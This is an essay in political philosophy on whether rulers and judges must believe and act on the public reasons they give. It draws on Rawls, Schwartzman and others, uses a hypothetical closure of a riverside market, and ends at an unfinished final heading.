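# Sincerity in public reason: must rulers act on the reasons they give?

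## What is public justification, and where does sincerity enter it?

Public justification is a standard for the use of political power. A law, tax or official order meets this standard when everyone who must obey it has sufficient reason, from their own point of view, to accept it. The idea grew out of the social contract theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau and Kant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* dates its modern form to the early 1990s, when the American philosopher John Rawls made it central to his account of liberal democracy.

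Philosophers who accept the standard disagree about how far it applies to a ruler's beliefs and motives. A ruler may openly give an excellent argument for a decision, yet have decided for another reason or not believe the argument at all. Citizens then have a good reason to accept the decision, but it is not the ruler's reason. Whether the decision is still legitimate depends on what public justification requires, and of whom.

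### Why the coerced must be able to accept the reasons

The argument starts from the view that people are free and equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains this as the idea that nobody is naturally subject to anybody else's authority, and that this is equally true of everyone. Yet the state enforces laws on everyone, including those who opposed them. A government could appeal to shared convictions about religion, morality and the good life if people had them, but people disagree about these things. Defenders of public justification assume that they always will, because people who reason well in favourable conditions still reach different conclusions. Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, calls this the fact of reasonable pluralism. If the disagreement came only from prejudice or self-interest, a ruler could perhaps ignore it.

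Public justification requires a law to rest on considerations that citizens could reasonably accept, even if they have not agreed to it. This standard lies between requiring people's actual consent, which would let a single obstinate citizen block any law, and requiring only that laws rest on true principles, which each faction is convinced it already has. Joseph Raz, a critic quoted at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that this middle ground is stable, because the more a theorist corrects people's actual views for error, the closer "what they would accept" comes to "what is correct".

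Many liberals base the demand for public justification on respect for persons. Charles Larmore argues that a ruler who secures obedience by threats alone treats people "merely as means, as objects of coercion", and bypasses their capacity to think about what they are told to do. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* likewise holds that justification to those subject to a law separates legitimate authority from brute force. The people coerced must be able to accept the reasoning as well as follow it. Rawls gives the example of Servetus, the theologian burned for heresy in Calvin's Geneva, who could understand why Calvin wanted him dead but had no reason, as a free and equal citizen, to accept Calvin's argument.

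Other defenders appeal to civic friendship, a valuable relationship among citizens who govern one another only on terms that all can accept, or to justice, which they think requires such terms. Sincerity probably matters more if the foundation is respect or friendship than if it is justice. Respect and friendship are partly a matter of how one person regards another, so what the ruler was thinking seems relevant to them, but it doesn't affect whether the terms are fair.

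### The principle

Under the public justification principle, a coercive law is justified if and only if every reasonable person subject to it has sufficient reason to endorse it. Philosophers dispute whether everyone must share the same reason (the consensus view) or may each have a different one (the convergence view), and this formulation is compatible with both.

A reason is sufficient when something supports it and nothing defeats it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a programme against poverty. Everyone may share the concern for the poor that supports the programme, but that concern does not yet justify it if another programme would reduce poverty more effectively. Rawls calls citizens reasonable when they offer one another fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do, even if this somewhat harms their own interests. Most theorists also ask what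 people would accept if they had better information and made fewer mistakes in reasoning, since otherwise spite or confusion could defeat a good law.

The principle of public justification describes a relation between a law and the reasons that citizens have. It places no condition on the ruler. A citizen can have a reason that nobody has ever presented to her, and the reasons need not be common knowledge. Gerald Gaus, one of the main theorists of the convergence view, held that a society can arrive at justified rules by social evolution, without anyone designing or foreseeing them. Such rules have no author whose sincerity anyone could question. If sincerity is a condition of legitimate rule, it must therefore come from a further requirement on the people who make and support laws.

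### Who owes public reasons

A public reason is a consideration that all reasonable citizens can accept as citizens, whatever their religion or philosophy. Public safety and equal liberty qualify, but the will of God does not. The greatest happiness doesn't qualify either if the speaker means utilitarianism as a complete moral philosophy, because Rawls treats secular doctrines of that breadth like religious ones.

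He places the duty to reason in this way mainly on three groups: judges, government officials (especially chief executives and legislators), and candidates for office together with their campaign managers. Under this *duty of civility*, they must explain their positions on fundamental political questions to other citizens in terms of the conception of justice they regard as the most reasonable. Voters share the duty. They should imagine themselves as legislators, ask which statutes they could support with reasons others might accept, and repudiate officials who violate public reason. The duty is moral, not legal, because a legal duty would conflict with freedom of speech. It does not extend to churches, universities or the press.

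The duty allows anyone to bring a religious or philosophical doctrine into political debate, provided that in due course they also give public reasons sufficient to support the same conclusion. Rawls calls this condition the proviso and adds that people must satisfy it in good faith.

Some defenders of public justification require much less than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts on which public justification is a test for laws and institutions, while ordinary citizens, and perhaps even elected officials, may argue from any of their convictions. A philosopher who holds such a view may still want officials to be honest, but cannot base that demand on the duty of civility. Philosophers also disagree about scope. Rawls confines the duty to constitutional essentials, such as the right to vote and the basic liberties, and to matters of basic justice, such as the distribution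 of income. Jonathan Quong, a leading defender of the consensus view, applies public justification to laws in general. The wider scope suits questions about the honesty of rulers better, since most of what officials do does not raise constitutional questions.

### What Rawls says about belief

Sincerity enters through Rawls's account of when the use of political power is legitimate. Rawls writes that we use power properly only if we "sincerely believe" that the reasons we would give for our political actions are sufficient, and reasonably think that our fellow citizens could reasonably accept those reasons.

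This puts two conditions on whoever uses power. They must believe that their reasons are sufficient, and they must judge that others could accept them. Rawls requires the second judgement to be reasonable as well as honest. The reasons are those we *would* offer if we were stating them as government officials, so the criterion also covers a voter who never explains her vote. Rawls does not require the reasons to be sufficient in fact. Suppose an official misreads an engineer's report, sincerely concludes that a dam is about to fail, and orders an evacuation. She meets the condition on belief, though the residents may have had no sufficient reason to leave. Conversely, a law that everyone has sufficient reason to endorse may come from a legislator who thinks the case for it is poor.

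Rawls's earlier requirement was weaker. In a passage from *Political Liberalism* quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we need only sincerely believe that other citizens may reasonably accept our reasons as a justification. Unlike the 1997 version, this would allow an official to offer an argument he himself found too weak, as long as he thought others might reasonably find it strong enough.

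Neither wording mentions the official's motive. An official who sincerely believes the stated reason is sufficient, but acted for an entirely different one, meets the criterion as written. Rawls comes closer to motive elsewhere in the essay, where he says that officials realise the ideal of public reason when they "act from and follow" it. He repeats the phrase shortly before the criterion, when explaining what makes a majority's enactment legitimate law. Kant, whose ethics shaped Rawls's own, distinguished acting *from* duty, where duty motivates the agent, from merely doing what duty requires. If Rawls had that contrast in mind, an official with a hidden motive falls short of the ideal, even if they sincerely believe the stated reason is sufficient.

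Other passages count against this reading. Rawls says that political values are not puppets that religious or philosophical doctrines control from behind the scenes. Yet the only sign of distortion he recognises is an unreasonable ordering of those values, which one can check for without knowing what produced it. He also holds that the abolitionists and the civil rights movement fulfilled the proviso, though he admits he does not know whether they saw themselves as doing so. It was enough that their religious doctrines supported basic constitutional values, as they asserted. So the essay does not settle whether motive matters, but in the criterion, where Rawls states his idea of legitimacy, he asks only for belief.

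Later theorists have mostly followed him in this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many accounts of public reason include a sincerity principle, under which people should support only rules they sincerely believe pass the test. It is less clear that the principle holds outside Rawls's well-ordered society, where citizens share a commitment to justice and know that they share it. Elsewhere, a sincere participant may lose to opponents who argue cynically.

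### Three ways a reason can bear on a decision

Much of the difficulty arises because "reason" can mean three different things. A *sufficient reason* is strong enough to justify the decision by itself, even if no one acted on it or thought of it. An *operative reason* is a consideration that led the decision-maker to its decision, and all the operative reasons together make up the *decision basis*. An *offered reason* is one the decision-maker states publicly. A single consideration can be all three. Believing that a reason is sufficient is also different from acting on it. A man may be convinced that exercise is good for his heart but go to the gym only because a friend works there.

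*Motive Matters*, a paper on liberalism and insincerity, describes someone who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people. Without that dislike, he would oppose it less strongly or not at all. He can recite respectable arguments for his position, since reasonable people disagree about affirmative action. The paper nevertheless denies that he is a reasonable person engaged in public reasoning, because reasonable people disagree "for good reasons, not merely with good reasons". The example also contains a rough test for an operative reason, which is whether the decision would change without it. The test can fail when a person has two motives, either of which would have been enough.

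### The riverside market

A town holds its market on low ground beside a river. The ruler orders the market closed, citing flood risk. The order is coercive because traders who set up stalls anyway face a fine and removal by guards. Flood risk is a public reason because people of every religion and philosophy have an interest in staying safe from floods.

In case A the danger is great enough to justify the closure, the ruler believes that it is, and closes the market because of it. In case B the danger is just as great and the ruler believes that it justifies the closure, but it plays no part in the decision. In case C the danger is great enough, but the ruler does not believe so, perhaps thinking that the engineers exaggerate. In case D the danger is too small to justify the closure, and the ruler knows it.

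In cases B, C and D the ruler has a hidden basis, which can be benevolent or self-serving. In the benevolent variant, the ruler thinks that the drinking and haggling at the market coarsen people, and that the townspeople will lead better lives if it closes. The benefit may be real, but it depends on a view of the good life that many townspeople reasonably reject, so they would not accept it as a ground for closing the market. In the self-serving variant, the ruler wants to disperse political opponents who meet and recruit among the stalls. Because the order's purpose is to weaken the opposition, it raises a constitutional question even on Rawls's narrower scope.

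The table shows how the principle and the criterion apply to each case, assuming that no other consideration would justify the closure and that the ruler reasonably thinks the townspeople could accept flood risk as a reason.

| Case | Is flood risk sufficient? | Does the ruler believe so? | Did the ruler act on it? | Does the closure satisfy the public justification principle? | Does the ruler meet the 1997 criterion? |
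|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, as worded |
| C | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| D | No | No | No | No | No |

Case D is the plainest abuse but the least useful for deciding whether sincerity matters, because the closure would lack a justification even if the ruler were honest. The deceit is a further wrong. Cases B and C are harder because the townspeople have sufficient reason to accept the order. If the ruler in case C does wrong, the wrong must have something to do with not believing the reason given. In case B the ruler believes the reason, so only the motive is open to objection. The principle and the criterion also lead to the same verdict on a ruler who wants to improve the townspeople and one who wants to scatter the opposition. Most people would probably judge the second more harshly, and anyone whose theory considers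 only belief has to explain that reaction in some other way or dismiss it.

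## What might a sincerity requirement demand?

Many people would call the rulers in cases B and C insincere, although the ruler in case B believes the stated reason and the ruler in case C does not. People can be insincere by saying what they do not believe, misleading others with a true statement, withholding their main reason, or refusing to defend a claim when challenged. A rule against one of these failings may permit the others, and the argument for that rule may not apply to them.

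### Saying what one believes

*Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman 2008), an essay on whether judges must believe the reasons they give in their opinions, defines sincerity narrowly. On this definition, a person who says something is sincere if and only if they intend to say it and believe it. A person can meet both conditions, only the first, only the second, or neither.

| | A believes that p | A does not believe that p |
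|---|---|---|
| A intends to say that p | Sincere | Insincere |
| A does not intend to say that p | Neither | Neither |

The bottom row covers slips of the tongue. Schwartzman imagines someone who thinks that Justice X is always right and Justice Y always wrong, but who confuses the two in a heated argument and says that Justice X is always wrong. She doesn't believe this, but she didn't intend to misrepresent her view, so she has only made a mistake. A slip can also express a real belief. If a ruler means to say that the market is closing "to prevent drownings" but says "to prevent meetings" by accident, the ruler has told the townspeople the real reason without being sincere.

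Under this definition a sincere statement can be false, and the speaker can have doubts about it. The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire used the word more strictly, to mean "undividedness or singleness of mind". In his sense people are sincere only if they hold a belief without reservation, confusion or inner conflict, and they must keep examining themselves to find out whether they do. Suppose the ruler concludes that flood risk justifies closing the market, but still half suspects the engineers of exaggerating. Announcing that conclusion would be sincere in Schwartzman's sense but not in Hampshire's. Hampshire's standard seems a poor one for governments, because it would count against officials who take objections to their own policies seriously.

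People can also be wrong about what they believe. Schwartzman concedes that it is probably more accurate to ask whether speakers believe *that they believe* what they say, so that a mistake about their own beliefs doesn't in itself make them insincere. He then sets this aside and assumes that people know their own beliefs. That assumption is less safe for a ruler who badly wants the market closed and so has a strong motive to find the engineers convincing.

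### Saying enough

A sincere person can still leave things out, whereas candour requires some disclosure. Schwartzman finds two definitions of candour in the literature on judges. On the narrower one, a judge is candid if and only if he gives enough information to avoid knowingly misleading others about a decision. On the broader one, he is candid if and only if he discloses everything he believes to be relevant to the decision.

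St Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop, was sincere without being candid in either sense. According to a story that Schwartzman takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, Athanasius was rowing on a river when his persecutors, rowing the other way, asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past them. He believed what he said and meant to say it, but he knew that it would mislead them. Sylvie Loriaux, in the introduction to Baiasu and Loriaux's *Sincerity in Politics and International Relations*, sets a stricter standard. She agrees that sincere people may keep secrets, but thinks that they may not conceal part of the truth to steer what others believe, as Athanasius did, so by her standard he was insincere.

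Schwartzman distinguishes the two kinds of candour using the case of a judge, J, who sits with two colleagues, K and L. All three agree on the outcome. J thinks that two legal reasons, R1 and R2, are each sufficient for it. He prefers R1, which would extend the law in a direction he favours, but K and L think R1 is legally incorrect and accept only R2. J has to write the court's opinion, and he rests it on R2 alone for the sake of unanimity. He is sincere, because he believes that R2 is sufficient. He is also candid in the narrower sense, because he misleads nobody about the basis of the court's judgment. He is not candid in the broader sense, because he withholds the reason he finds most compelling.

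In Schwartzman's view J has done nothing wrong. J has given the parties a reason he believes adequate, and a judge who tells them everything else goes beyond his duty. Full disclosure may be impossible, since there is always a deeper explanation to give, and it would not always be welcome. Critics of candour have argued that a duty to disclose everything relevant would fill legal opinions with abuse, because a judge's contempt for a colleague might help lawyers understand how a court works.

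Schwartzman is stricter about what judges do say. If they only had to include one reason they believed sufficient, they could hide it among others they thought worthless. So his final principle forbids them to offer any reason they do not believe sufficient. A ruler bound by it could not follow the flood warning with a complaint about dirty stalls that the ruler knew was baseless. Read literally, the principle would also rule out considerations that justify a decision only when combined, unless the combination counts as a single reason.

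Like judge J, the ruler in case B believes the published reason but withholds another. But J's court decided on R2, the only ground that all three judges shared, whereas the ruler decided alone and on a ground other than the published one. How bad this is depends partly on the wording of the announcement. If the ruler says only that flood risk justifies closing the market, the statement is sincere. It still fails the narrower test of candour, as Athanasius's answer did, if the ruler knows that the townspeople will take flood risk to be why the market closed. If the ruler says "I am closing the market because of the flood risk", the statement is insincere, because it is a claim about the ruler's motive that the ruler knows is false.

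### Answering for what one says

Chrisman (2022) says in *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate* that people who complain about untrustworthy politicians often conflate two faults. The politicians may lack *expressive sincerity*, meaning they do not really think what they say, or they may lack *discursive integrity*, meaning they do not take responsibility for what they say by backing it up or modifying it when others disagree. Chrisman connects the first ideal with John Locke's theory of communication, in which words express ideas already in the speaker's mind. He connects the second with the theory of Charles Sanders Peirce, the American pragmatist, in which people who assert something make themselves answerable for its truth.

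Someone who meets every objection with "it's just my opinion" may be sincere, but nobody can rely on them to defend the claim. Chrisman also knows philosophers who argue endlessly for a position and leave him unsure whether they believe it. In the riverside town, the ruler in case A might refuse to discuss the engineers' figures, while the ruler in case C might answer every question about them.

Chrisman thinks public debate needs more attention to discursive integrity. He considers an official who justifies the use of force with reasons she does not believe but knows will convince the people affected. Her reasons may still be good, and others may reach a better decision by examining them. But if she also refused to defend or revise them, the discussion could not progress. On disputed political questions, a speaker's sincerity gives others little reason to agree, because someone equally sincere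 will usually say the opposite, and so listeners have to examine the reasons given.

He also doubts that there is always a fact about what a person believes. Many people say that eating meat causes extreme cruelty to animals, but eat it anyway. Some philosophers treat a belief as a set of dispositions to think and behave in certain ways, and in their view a person with only some of these dispositions may be somewhere between believing and not believing. If so, there may be no answer to whether that person spoke sincerely. It is easier to tell whether they respond to objections.

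This is a real but limited difficulty for any requirement that refers to belief. It might excuse a ruler who wavers over a complicated forecast, but not the ruler in case D, who knows that the danger is too small. Discursive integrity also can't replace the other demands, because it applies to what people say, not to what they do. After the traders refuted the flood argument, the ruler could withdraw it and still keep the market closed. Chrisman mentions a similar example from the philosopher Mark Lance, in which a politician justifies his statements well and retracts them when he meets a good objection, but doesn't act on them because he doesn't really believe them.

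### From the weakest requirement to the strongest

The possible requirements differ in how much they demand of the person giving the reason. The weakest is *sufficiency*, which requires only that the offered reason actually be strong enough. It is hardly a sincerity requirement, since it has nothing to do with the speaker's state of mind.

*Acceptability* requires the speaker to think that others could reasonably accept the reason. Tyndal (2019), in *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement*, sets out a detailed version by Jonathan Quong. Under Quong's principle, citizens may endorse a policy only if they reasonably believe that both they and their fellow citizens are justified in endorsing it. They may also offer one another only arguments that they reasonably believe the other person would be justified in accepting. As worded, the principle does not expressly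 require speakers to find the arguments they offer convincing. *Motive Matters* describes an even looser constraint, under which speakers need only believe that someone could reasonably give their public reasons significant weight.

*Belief* requires the speaker to think the reason sufficient. Rawls's 1997 criterion combines this with acceptability, at least if "sufficient" means sufficient in the speaker's own judgement. In a chapter of Baiasu and Loriaux's volume, Enrico Zoffoli takes the word to mean that the people addressed have sufficient reason to accept the proposal, which would bring the criterion closer to Quong's principle. A stricter variant requires the best reason the speaker has or, in *Motive Matters*, the strongest set of public reasons the speaker knows. Schwartzman rejects this variant for judges because it would forbid compromises like J's.

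The *motivation requirement* adds that an adequate public reason must motivate the person who offers it. Robert Audi, one of its defenders, asks why a reason should motivate other people if it does not motivate the person giving it.

*Disclosure* requires the decision-maker to reveal every operative reason. This differs from candour in Schwartzman's broader sense, which covers whatever the speaker believes relevant, including considerations that played no part in the decision. An official who thought a personal grudge irrelevant to the merits of a policy could leave it out and still be candid in that sense, but would fail the disclosure requirement if the grudge had influenced the decision. The requirement is sometimes impossible to meet, because people cannot reveal motives they have hidden from themselves.

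Someone can meet a more demanding requirement and fail a weaker one. The official who misread the report on the dam met the belief requirement, though her reason may not have actually been sufficient. A tyrant who announces that he is closing the market to scatter his opponents has disclosed everything but given the townspeople no public reason. Anyone who defends a demanding requirement will therefore usually want the weaker ones too. The table applies each requirement separately to the flood risk the ruler cites.

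| Requirement | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: flood risk justifies the closure | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| Acceptability: the ruler thinks the townspeople could reasonably accept flood risk as a reason | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Belief: the ruler thinks flood risk sufficient | Met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Motivation: flood risk moves the ruler to close the market | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
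| Disclosure: the ruler reveals every operative reason | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

All four rulers meet the acceptability requirement because flood risk is the kind of reason the townspeople can accept. On a stricter reading, the ruler must also think the townspeople could reasonably find the risk great enough. The ruler in case D would then fail the requirement, at least if the townspeople had seen the engineers' figures.

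Case B is the only one in which the ruler meets the belief requirement but fails the motivation requirement. The objection to the ruler in case C may be that nobody should impose a decision on others for a reason they themselves reject, but the ruler in case B accepts the reason completely, so critics need another argument. They can object to a lack of candour, because the announcement misleads the townspeople, but this objection would no longer apply if the ruler admitted to having other motives. Or they can hold that a ruler must act on an adequate public reason, in which case admitting to other motives would not help.

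The motivation and disclosure requirements give the same results in the table only because the rulers in cases B, C and D act entirely on their hidden basis. Suppose instead that a ruler closes the market both to protect people from the flood and to scatter the opposition, would have closed it for either reason alone, and mentions only the flood. This ruler meets the motivation requirement, because a sufficient public reason contributed to the decision, but not the disclosure requirement.

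## Why should those who coerce believe the reasons they give?

The ruler in case C gives the townspeople a reason that justifies closing the market. They can study the engineers' figures, find them sound and move their stalls. Anyone who thinks the ruler's disbelief still matters has to explain what the townspeople lose by it. Schwartzman offers an explanation for judges, and his later article *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011) defends a similar principle for citizens and public officials in general.

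### From coercion to sincerity

Schwartzman starts from the claim that judges must have sufficient reasons for their decisions. People who go to court voluntarily want a ruling that responds to their arguments; otherwise they could toss a coin. People forced to appear have a stronger complaint against an arbitrary ruling, and he calls imposing one on them a form of oppression. Precedent also extends the decision to others who took no part in the case. His most basic reason, like Larmore's, is respect for people's capacity to respond to reasons, which applies equally to a ruler who closes a market.

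Trial judges often sustain or overrule an objection without giving a reason, though they may have an excellent one. Schwartzman therefore argues separately for publicity, on the ground that the losing party cannot assess or accept a reason without knowing what it is. He cites Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who reported as an appeals judge in Washington that her court promised an immediate decision to litigants willing to do without a written opinion. Nobody had accepted the offer in her nearly five years there.

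A weaker condition, which comes from Kant, requires only that a judge *could* announce her principle without defeating its purpose. A judge who secretly follows the rule that criminal defendants always lose fails this test, because announcing the rule would provoke too much resistance. But it is hard to say how much imagined resistance is too much, and a judge who passes the test may still keep her reasons from the parties. Schwartzman requires judges to actually make their reasons available, as they do when they publish opinions.

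He thinks that publication shows respect for people as reasoners and exposes mistakes. Judges take more care when they expect criticism, and they often find gaps in an argument by writing it down. Critics can point out prejudice, and people who know relevant facts may come forward once they see what the judge has assumed. A good objection may succeed on appeal or in a later case. In the riverside town, an old trader who reads the flood argument might remember that the water has never risen past the lowest step.

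These benefits depend on sincerity. If the ruler in case C publishes an argument he rejects, the traders may spend weeks on the engineers' figures without addressing what persuaded him, so nobody can scrutinize or correct his real reasons. The 2011 article relies mainly on this point because it defends publicity chiefly as a way to improve political decisions. It responds to critics who say that public reason encourages insincerity because people who are not allowed to base a law on their deepest convictions will look for respectable arguments to use instead.

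### The principles and how they come apart

Schwartzman states two principles for judges, each of them a necessary condition of legitimate adjudication.

| | Public legal justification | Judicial sincerity |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge needs | A reason that is sufficient for the decision | A reason that the judge believes sufficient for the decision |
| What the judge must do | Make that reason known to the people the decision governs | Make that reason known to the people the decision governs |

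Schwartzman's final principle, an amended version of judicial sincerity, bars judges from asserting any reason they do not believe is sufficient. Judges may still discuss other reasons, as long as they don't present them as their own.

The principles give different results when applied to rulers. In the table, the ruler with the dirty stalls believes the flood argument, which is sound, but adds a hygiene complaint she knows is baseless. The dam official is the one who misread the engineer's report, and we assume the dam was in fact safe.

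| Ruler or official | Public legal justification | Judicial sincerity | Amended judicial sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases A and B | Met | Met | Met |
| Case C | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Dam official | Not met | Met | Met |
| Ruler with the dirty stalls | Met | Met | Not met |
| Case D | Not met | Not met | Not met |

Case C and the dam official show that neither of the two original principles entails the other. Schwartzman says that a conscientious judge who reasons badly may deserve praise but has still not justified her use of authority.

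The result for case C depends on what it means to "have" a reason. Schwartzman allows that a judge might have a sufficient reason without believing it sufficient. A judge can satisfy public legal justification while violating sincerity only if this is possible. But earlier in the essay he says that justification requires judges at least to reach a considered view of how to resolve the claims before them. If having a reason means having reached such a view based on that reason, public legal justification already includes a belief requirement, and the ruler in case C violates both principles.

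In a talk based on the essay, Schwartzman gives a real example. Justice Lewis Powell of the US Supreme Court thought so little of his colleague Harry Blackmun's opinion in a tax case that he said privately he would have had a junior lawyer fired for it. But he agreed with the outcome and signed the opinion, telling a clerk that he did not want to upset Blackmun, who was still deciding whether to join him in a major case on affirmative action. Powell violated the principle of judicial sincerity if he thought the reasoning insufficient, but complied if he thought it adequate and would only have preferred other grounds, though the parties to the tax case received the same opinion either way.

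### Golding's objection

The legal philosopher Martin Golding concludes from such cases that sincerity has no bearing on justification. He thinks it unfortunate when judges do not believe the reasons they give, but "the justifiability of the decision depends on how well the decision is reasoned". *Motive Matters* describes a political version of this view. In this version, public debate filters hypocrites' arguments along with everyone else's, so a policy that survives a free and fair debate is justified, and "belief is irrelevant if behavior meets minimum standards".

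Schwartzman replies that judges must rely on their own judgement to decide which reasons are sufficient. Other things being equal, the reasons they think sufficient are more likely to be so than those they think inadequate. Judges trying to give sufficient reasons should therefore give the ones they believe are sufficient, which is why he calls the duty of sincerity the "subjective correlative" of the duty to justify.

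This is a sensible reply, but it makes sincerity a means to an end. Schwartzman began by complaining that the usual defences of judicial candour appeal to good consequences and so miss the force of the ordinary conviction that lying is wrong in itself. His own argument starts from citizens' right to a justification, but he defends sincerity as the best way of satisfying that right. In the talk he himself divides the argument into a part about people's rights and a part about how best to satisfy them. It follows that a judge who gives a good reason without believing it puts the parties' right at risk but does not violate it.

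The size of the risk depends on how well the ruler judges. Suppose that, before anyone assesses it, there is a 50% chance that the flood risk is great enough to justify the closure. Suppose also that the engineers judge such questions correctly 90% of the time and the ruler 60% of the time, and that the engineers' mistakes are independent of the ruler's.

| Engineers think the risk sufficient | Ruler thinks the risk sufficient | Chance that it is |
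|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 93% |
| Yes | No | 86% |
| No | Yes | 14% |

Schwartzman's claim, as he states it, holds with these invented figures. If the engineers accept an argument, the ruler's agreement raises the chance that it is sufficient from 86 to 93 per cent. But an argument that the engineers accept and the ruler rejects is six times as likely to be sufficient as one that the ruler accepts and the engineers reject. A town with such a ruler would do better to insist on the engineers' endorsement than on the ruler's sincerity. Schwartzman could answer that a ruler who knew these figures ought to defer to the engineers, and would then believe the argument. That seems right, so case C usually involves some fault in the ruler's thinking as well as in his speech.

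The argument from scrutiny also does not fully match the principle it supports. Schwartzman objects that insincere reasons keep the *actual* grounds of a decision out of public debate. Yet his principle, even as amended, requires only that the judge believe the published reason is sufficient, and the ruler in case B believes this. The traders in case B still cannot examine the ruler's dislike of haggling or his fear of the opposition, and neither can the traders in case C. If the problem is that the operative reason is hidden, the argument supports requiring disclosure as well as sincerity. Schwartzman accepts that scrutiny gives some support to fuller disclosure, but he classes complete candour as going beyond duty. That answer works well for a judge who omits an extra legal argument, but less well for a ruler who omits the only consideration that moved him.

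### Taking away the risk of error

Schwartzman grants that if judges were infallible, public justification might not be necessary. They are fallible, he says, because they lack full information and could not process all of it even if they had it. This is true of every human ruler, so the concession does not weaken his argument in practice. But it raises the question of how much of the case for sincerity rests on the risk of mistakes, which matters more as the ruler becomes more competent.

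To find out, we can imagine an ordinary ruler whose orders take effect only after an infallible panel has checked the published reason. Case C can then occur, but no insufficient reason gets through. Imagining an infallible ruler would be less useful, because she would believe a reason sufficient exactly when it was. If she rejected the flood argument, it would be a bad one, so case C could never arise and the two principles would always agree. With the panel, Schwartzman's reply to Golding no longer applies, because the ruler's belief adds nothing to the panel's verdict. Anyone who still thinks that the ruler wrongs the townspeople needs another argument.

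Part of Schwartzman's appeal to respect survives, more than his concession suggests. However reliable the panel is, traders cannot assess or accept the reason for closing the market if they never learn it, so respect for them as reasoners still calls for publishing a sufficient reason. But the ruler in case C has published one, and the traders can fully assess it, so this kind of respect does not require the ruler to believe it.

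The argument supports a requirement of belief only if we add that justifying something to people means dealing with them in good faith. Zoffoli quotes Thomas Nagel's version, in which we try "in good faith" to offer fellow citizens grounds that we believe they have reason to accept. The ruler in case C isn't trying to do this. He has found an argument that will persuade the traders, and he doesn't care whether it should. The panel improves the argument but leaves his attitude unchanged, so this objection doesn't depend on anyone's fallibility. Larmore's view of respect fits this objection well. According to David Estlund's essay *The Truth in Political Liberalism*, Larmore thinks that political liberalism must rest on a moral principle of respect whose authority is independent of public reason. Rulers would presumably owe people that respect even if their reasoning needed no correction.

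Good faith of this kind concerns what the ruler thinks is a good reason *for the townspeople*. That can differ from what convinces him, which bears on Quong's claim that the convergence view allows insincerity. Zoffoli doubts that good faith can be a strict requirement. Sincerity depends on what people actually believe, whereas justification needs a standard for good reasons that does not. Rawls and his followers try to avoid taking sides on what makes a belief well founded, since reasonable people disagree about that too. If they also base public justification on sincere belief, Zoffoli argues, they have to let badly founded beliefs justify coercion. He concludes that sincerity is only a virtue in those who deliberate. His objection applies to anyone who treats sincere belief as enough to justify coercion. It is weaker against Schwartzman, who keeps sufficiency as a separate condition, so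 that the dam official's mistake is still a failure of justification.

**Manipulation.** The political theorist Glen Newey argues in *Political deception*, a chapter in Baiasu and Loriaux's volume, that deceivers intend to give their victims a false belief and so make the victims' agency a mere means to their own ends, which is wrong unless something justifies it. He directs the argument against philosophers who think lying is worse than misleading. In his example, Brendan tells his traditionalist mother that he stayed at Brenda's until nine in the evening, when in fact he stayed all night. The statement is literally true, but Newey finds it hard to believe that saying he left at nine would have been much worse. What matters, on Newey's view, is what a reasonable listener would think the speaker was inviting her to believe.

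When an official gives a reason, reasonable listeners usually assume that the official accepts it and acted on it. Newey's argument therefore implies that the rulers in cases B and C both deceive the town, even if they choose their words carefully. The panel doesn't undermine this argument, because the traders end up with a false belief about their ruler however good the flood argument is.

Non-manipulation does not, however, support a requirement of belief. Suppose the ruler in case C announces, "The engineers think that the danger justifies closing the market. I don't, and I have other reasons for closing it, but here is their report." He deceives nobody about what he thinks, but he still fails Schwartzman's principle because he has given no reason that he himself believes sufficient. Non-manipulation requires rulers not to pretend to believe the reasons they give, so they can satisfy it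 either by believing those reasons or by admitting that they don't. It is also unclear whether deception affects the status of the order. The traders can resent a deceptive announcement and demand an apology while agreeing that the market had to close.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen's work on condemnation may explain what is odd about the ruler who admits his disbelief. Cohen argued that people who have done something similar to what they condemn lose the standing to condemn it, although what they say is correct. Mark Evans, discussing this idea in the same volume, stresses that the criticism remains justified and only the critic's authority to voice it suffers. Perhaps a ruler likewise loses the standing to demand obedience on the basis of an argument he rejects, while the argument still gives the traders a reason to move. The comparison is loose, since disagreeing with an argument is not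 like being guilty of an offence. Inspectors regularly enforce safety rules they privately think excessive, and few people would say they lack the standing to do so, though inspectors, unlike the ruler, did not make the rules.

**Trust.** Citizens in Rawls's well-ordered society want to act justly, but only if they can be reasonably sure that others will do the same. Rawls thought that they could reassure one another by reasoning publicly. *Public Reason's Chaos Theorem*, a paper in *Episteme*, argues that they cannot, because public reason often leaves several conclusions open. People can then use public reasons to argue for whichever conclusion suits their private interests. A ruler can cite the flood risk if closing the market would serve his own purposes, or the traders' livelihoods if keeping it open would.

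If people knew that everyone meant what they said, they could learn something about speakers' commitment to justice from hearing their public reasons. But those who argue from self-interest have a strong motive to sound sincere. The trust argument therefore explains why citizens would benefit from sincere rulers, but does not give them a way to recognise one. Schwartzman mentions that other defenders of judicial candour appeal to trust. He objects, as he does to all appeals to good consequences, that this does not explain why judges have a duty not to lie.

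The panel weakens this argument but doesn't remove it. The traders need not trust the ruler about this closure, since the panel has checked it, but they may still use his stated reason to predict what he will do next. If he closed the riverside market because of floods, they can expect him not to close a market on the hill, and may spend their savings on moving there. But a ruler who wanted to scatter his opponents will close the hill market too as soon as he finds a sufficient reason for it. This kind of trust depends more on the ruler's operative reasons than on his beliefs, because the ruler in case B believes the flood argument and is no more predictable than the ruler in case C.

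### Should public justification govern what people say at all?

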